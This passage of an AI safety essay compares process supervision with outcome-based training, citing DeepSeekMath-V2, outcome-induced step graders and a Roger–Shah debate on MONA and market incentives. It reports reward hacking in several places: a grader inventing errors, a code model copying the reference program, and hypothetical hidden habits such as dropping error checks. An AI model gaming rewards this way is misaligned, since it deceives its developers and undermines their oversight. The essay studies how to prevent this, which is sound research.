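Ten months after *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek was paying mathematicians to grade reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explained that correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning, and that many proofs have no final number to check. They trained a model to list the problems in a proof and score it 1 if it was rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fatally flawed.

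At first, the grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing errors. The team then trained a second grader to check the first one's criticisms. The second grader's average rating of those criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's proof scores were no less accurate.

The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess its own work. Its reward, provided it followed the required format, was

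0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its self-assigned score × quality of its self-criticism

A model that writes a fatally flawed proof and claims it is perfect receives no reward. If it admits the flaw and explains it well, it receives a reward of 0.24. As the model improved, its errors became harder to find, so the team had the graders examine each proof many times and used the results as new labels. These labels replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds. The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

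This was only partly process supervision, because each proof got a single score. But the score depended on the reasoning, as it did in the ScalePRM experiments, where a grader that read the steps did better than answer checks. It also shows that competition can give developers a commercial reason to grade more than the final answer, as when customers want a sound proof or medical advice that meets a list of criteria.

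Step judgements are also becoming cheaper. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a grader to reason about a solution, label each step and predict whether the solution was correct, but rewarded only the final prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels, their 4-billion-parameter grader's score on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first error, rose from 60.3 to 85.2. Zhang and colleagues had used a different model and trained their grader on human step labels, and it scored 56.5.

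The method works because checking the steps helps the grader predict the outcome. Fan and colleagues expect it to work less well when the grader can guess the outcome without checking, or when the steps only loosely determine success. On tasks for AI agents, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Any flaw in the outcome measure may also carry over to the step labels, as it does in *Math-Shepherd*.

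Jia and colleagues proved a related result about step rewards calculated from outcomes. They used a step's advantage, which is how much better the expected outcome is after that step than after a reference policy's average choice. Training on advantages leaves the best policy unchanged, whereas rewarding the expected outcome itself can favour a worse one. But, like potential-based rewards, advantages leave any incentive to cheat in place. Cheap step labels therefore make process supervision more competitive, but not necessarily safer.

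### Would developers pay to prevent harm they can't see?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, and Rohin Shah debated in early 2025 whether safety researchers should work on MONA, the formal version of approval in advance. Roger thought it obvious that shorter-sighted training would help with problems caused by long-term optimisation. He expected developers who ran into such problems to adopt it without prompting, in whatever version suited their product. He doubted that experiments in simple settings would make them more likely to do so.

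Shah replied that developers might see the problems without recognising the cause. He imagined a coding agent that learns to leave out error checks because the program then runs faster. The program later fails, and the developer concludes that nobody can anticipate everything. An agent trained with MONA might not learn this habit, and the developer could discover the benefit by comparing how often each agent's code was involved in later bugs. But someone would have to try MONA first, and fixing one bug at a time always looks like less work.

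*Kevin* (2025) describes developers making this kind of repair. They trained a model to write faster code for graphics chips, but it often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve. They switched to a more capable model, which optimised the easy operations and left the computationally heavy ones alone. They then added stricter checks that gave such code no reward. MONA might not have helped, since a model can copy a program in one step. Still, the case supports Shah's expectation that developers will try patches first.

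Shah thought developers could use MONA in real products almost immediately, since it had been about as hard to run as ordinary reinforcement learning. The main open question was how to supply approval based on effects far enough ahead for the model to perform well, and he didn't think anyone had tried to answer it for realistic tasks. A developer that waited for a crisis to try MONA would therefore get poor results at first, much worse than if it had practised.

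Roger agreed that Shah's scenario was plausible and would become more likely once such failures appeared in real products. They still disagreed, mostly about harm that nobody notices. Roger guessed that there would be no hidden reward hacking of this kind in the AI systems that companies would use to speed up safety research. He would spend the money on other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible. He would change his advice if MONA cost very little or there were good evidence that it prevented hidden problems with catastrophic consequences.

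Harm that developers can't detect is the hardest case for process supervision. In the example of the two developers, each gains 20 points of market share by training on outcomes and loses 10 to accidents. If the accidents are still years away, or nobody traces them to the training method, the developer sees only the gain. Even a one-point advantage would then make it switch. Customers can't correct this, because they know even less than the developer. The market may therefore give developers the least reason to use advance approval in the cases where it would be most valuable.

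### Lock-in, and what could change the incentive

Ought warned in 2022 that outcome training would be hard to reverse. A developer can start with components that people understand, then train them together to improve an overall score. The score rises, but the components gradually lose their separate meanings until nobody can inspect them one at a time. Ought pointed out that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had already replaced more structured ones. It also thought that OpenAI and DeepMind had better tools for outcome training and a research culture that favoured it even where it worked worse.

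In the forum version of its essay, Ought added that this lock-in applies much more to outcome-based systems. It hoped that an advanced process-based system could protect itself by rejecting changes that raised a score but made the roles of its parts less clear. But Ought conceded that this would protect only individual systems, and only if the line between clear and unclear roles was fairly sharp. Such a safeguard also wouldn't stop a competitor from building a different kind of system.

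DeepSeek moved from checking answers to grading proofs within a year, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm with a different reward. This suggests that lock-in is weaker for some forms of process supervision. Approval in advance would similarly require changes to the reward and to how training assigns credit. Returning to small components that people supervise separately would be much harder, because a developer would have to rebuild the system.

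Ought suggested that norms or laws, perhaps similar to existing rules on algorithmic transparency, could favour process supervision. In the example of the two developers, a penalty of more than 10 points for training on outcomes would remove the reason to switch. Making companies pay for the accidents they cause could have the same effect, but only for harm that someone can trace to them. A binding agreement would also work if each company could verify that the other was keeping it, which is difficult because products trained differently can look alike.

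Roger suggested that companies disclose enough about their training methods for outsiders to recognise when long-term optimisation might be causing a problem. Shah thought this would require drastically more openness, which would conflict with security and commercial secrecy unless only a very small group saw the details. Under approval in advance, such a group could check specifically whether anything that happens after an action affects its reward. A rule that merely required "process supervision" would be easier to evade, because a company could comply by adding step scores calculated from outcomes. The rule could also do harm if it pushed companies to grade models' private reasoning, which they now use for monitoring.

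Another approach is to make process supervision more competitive. If public research helped overseers give better approval, and so cut the market advantage of outcome training from 20 points to 8, neither developer in the example would need a penalty to stay with process supervision, as long as both knew about the 10 points of harm. Ought expected that if early advanced systems caused trouble, people would probably switch to process supervision for the most important uses, provided someone had already made it a realistic option.
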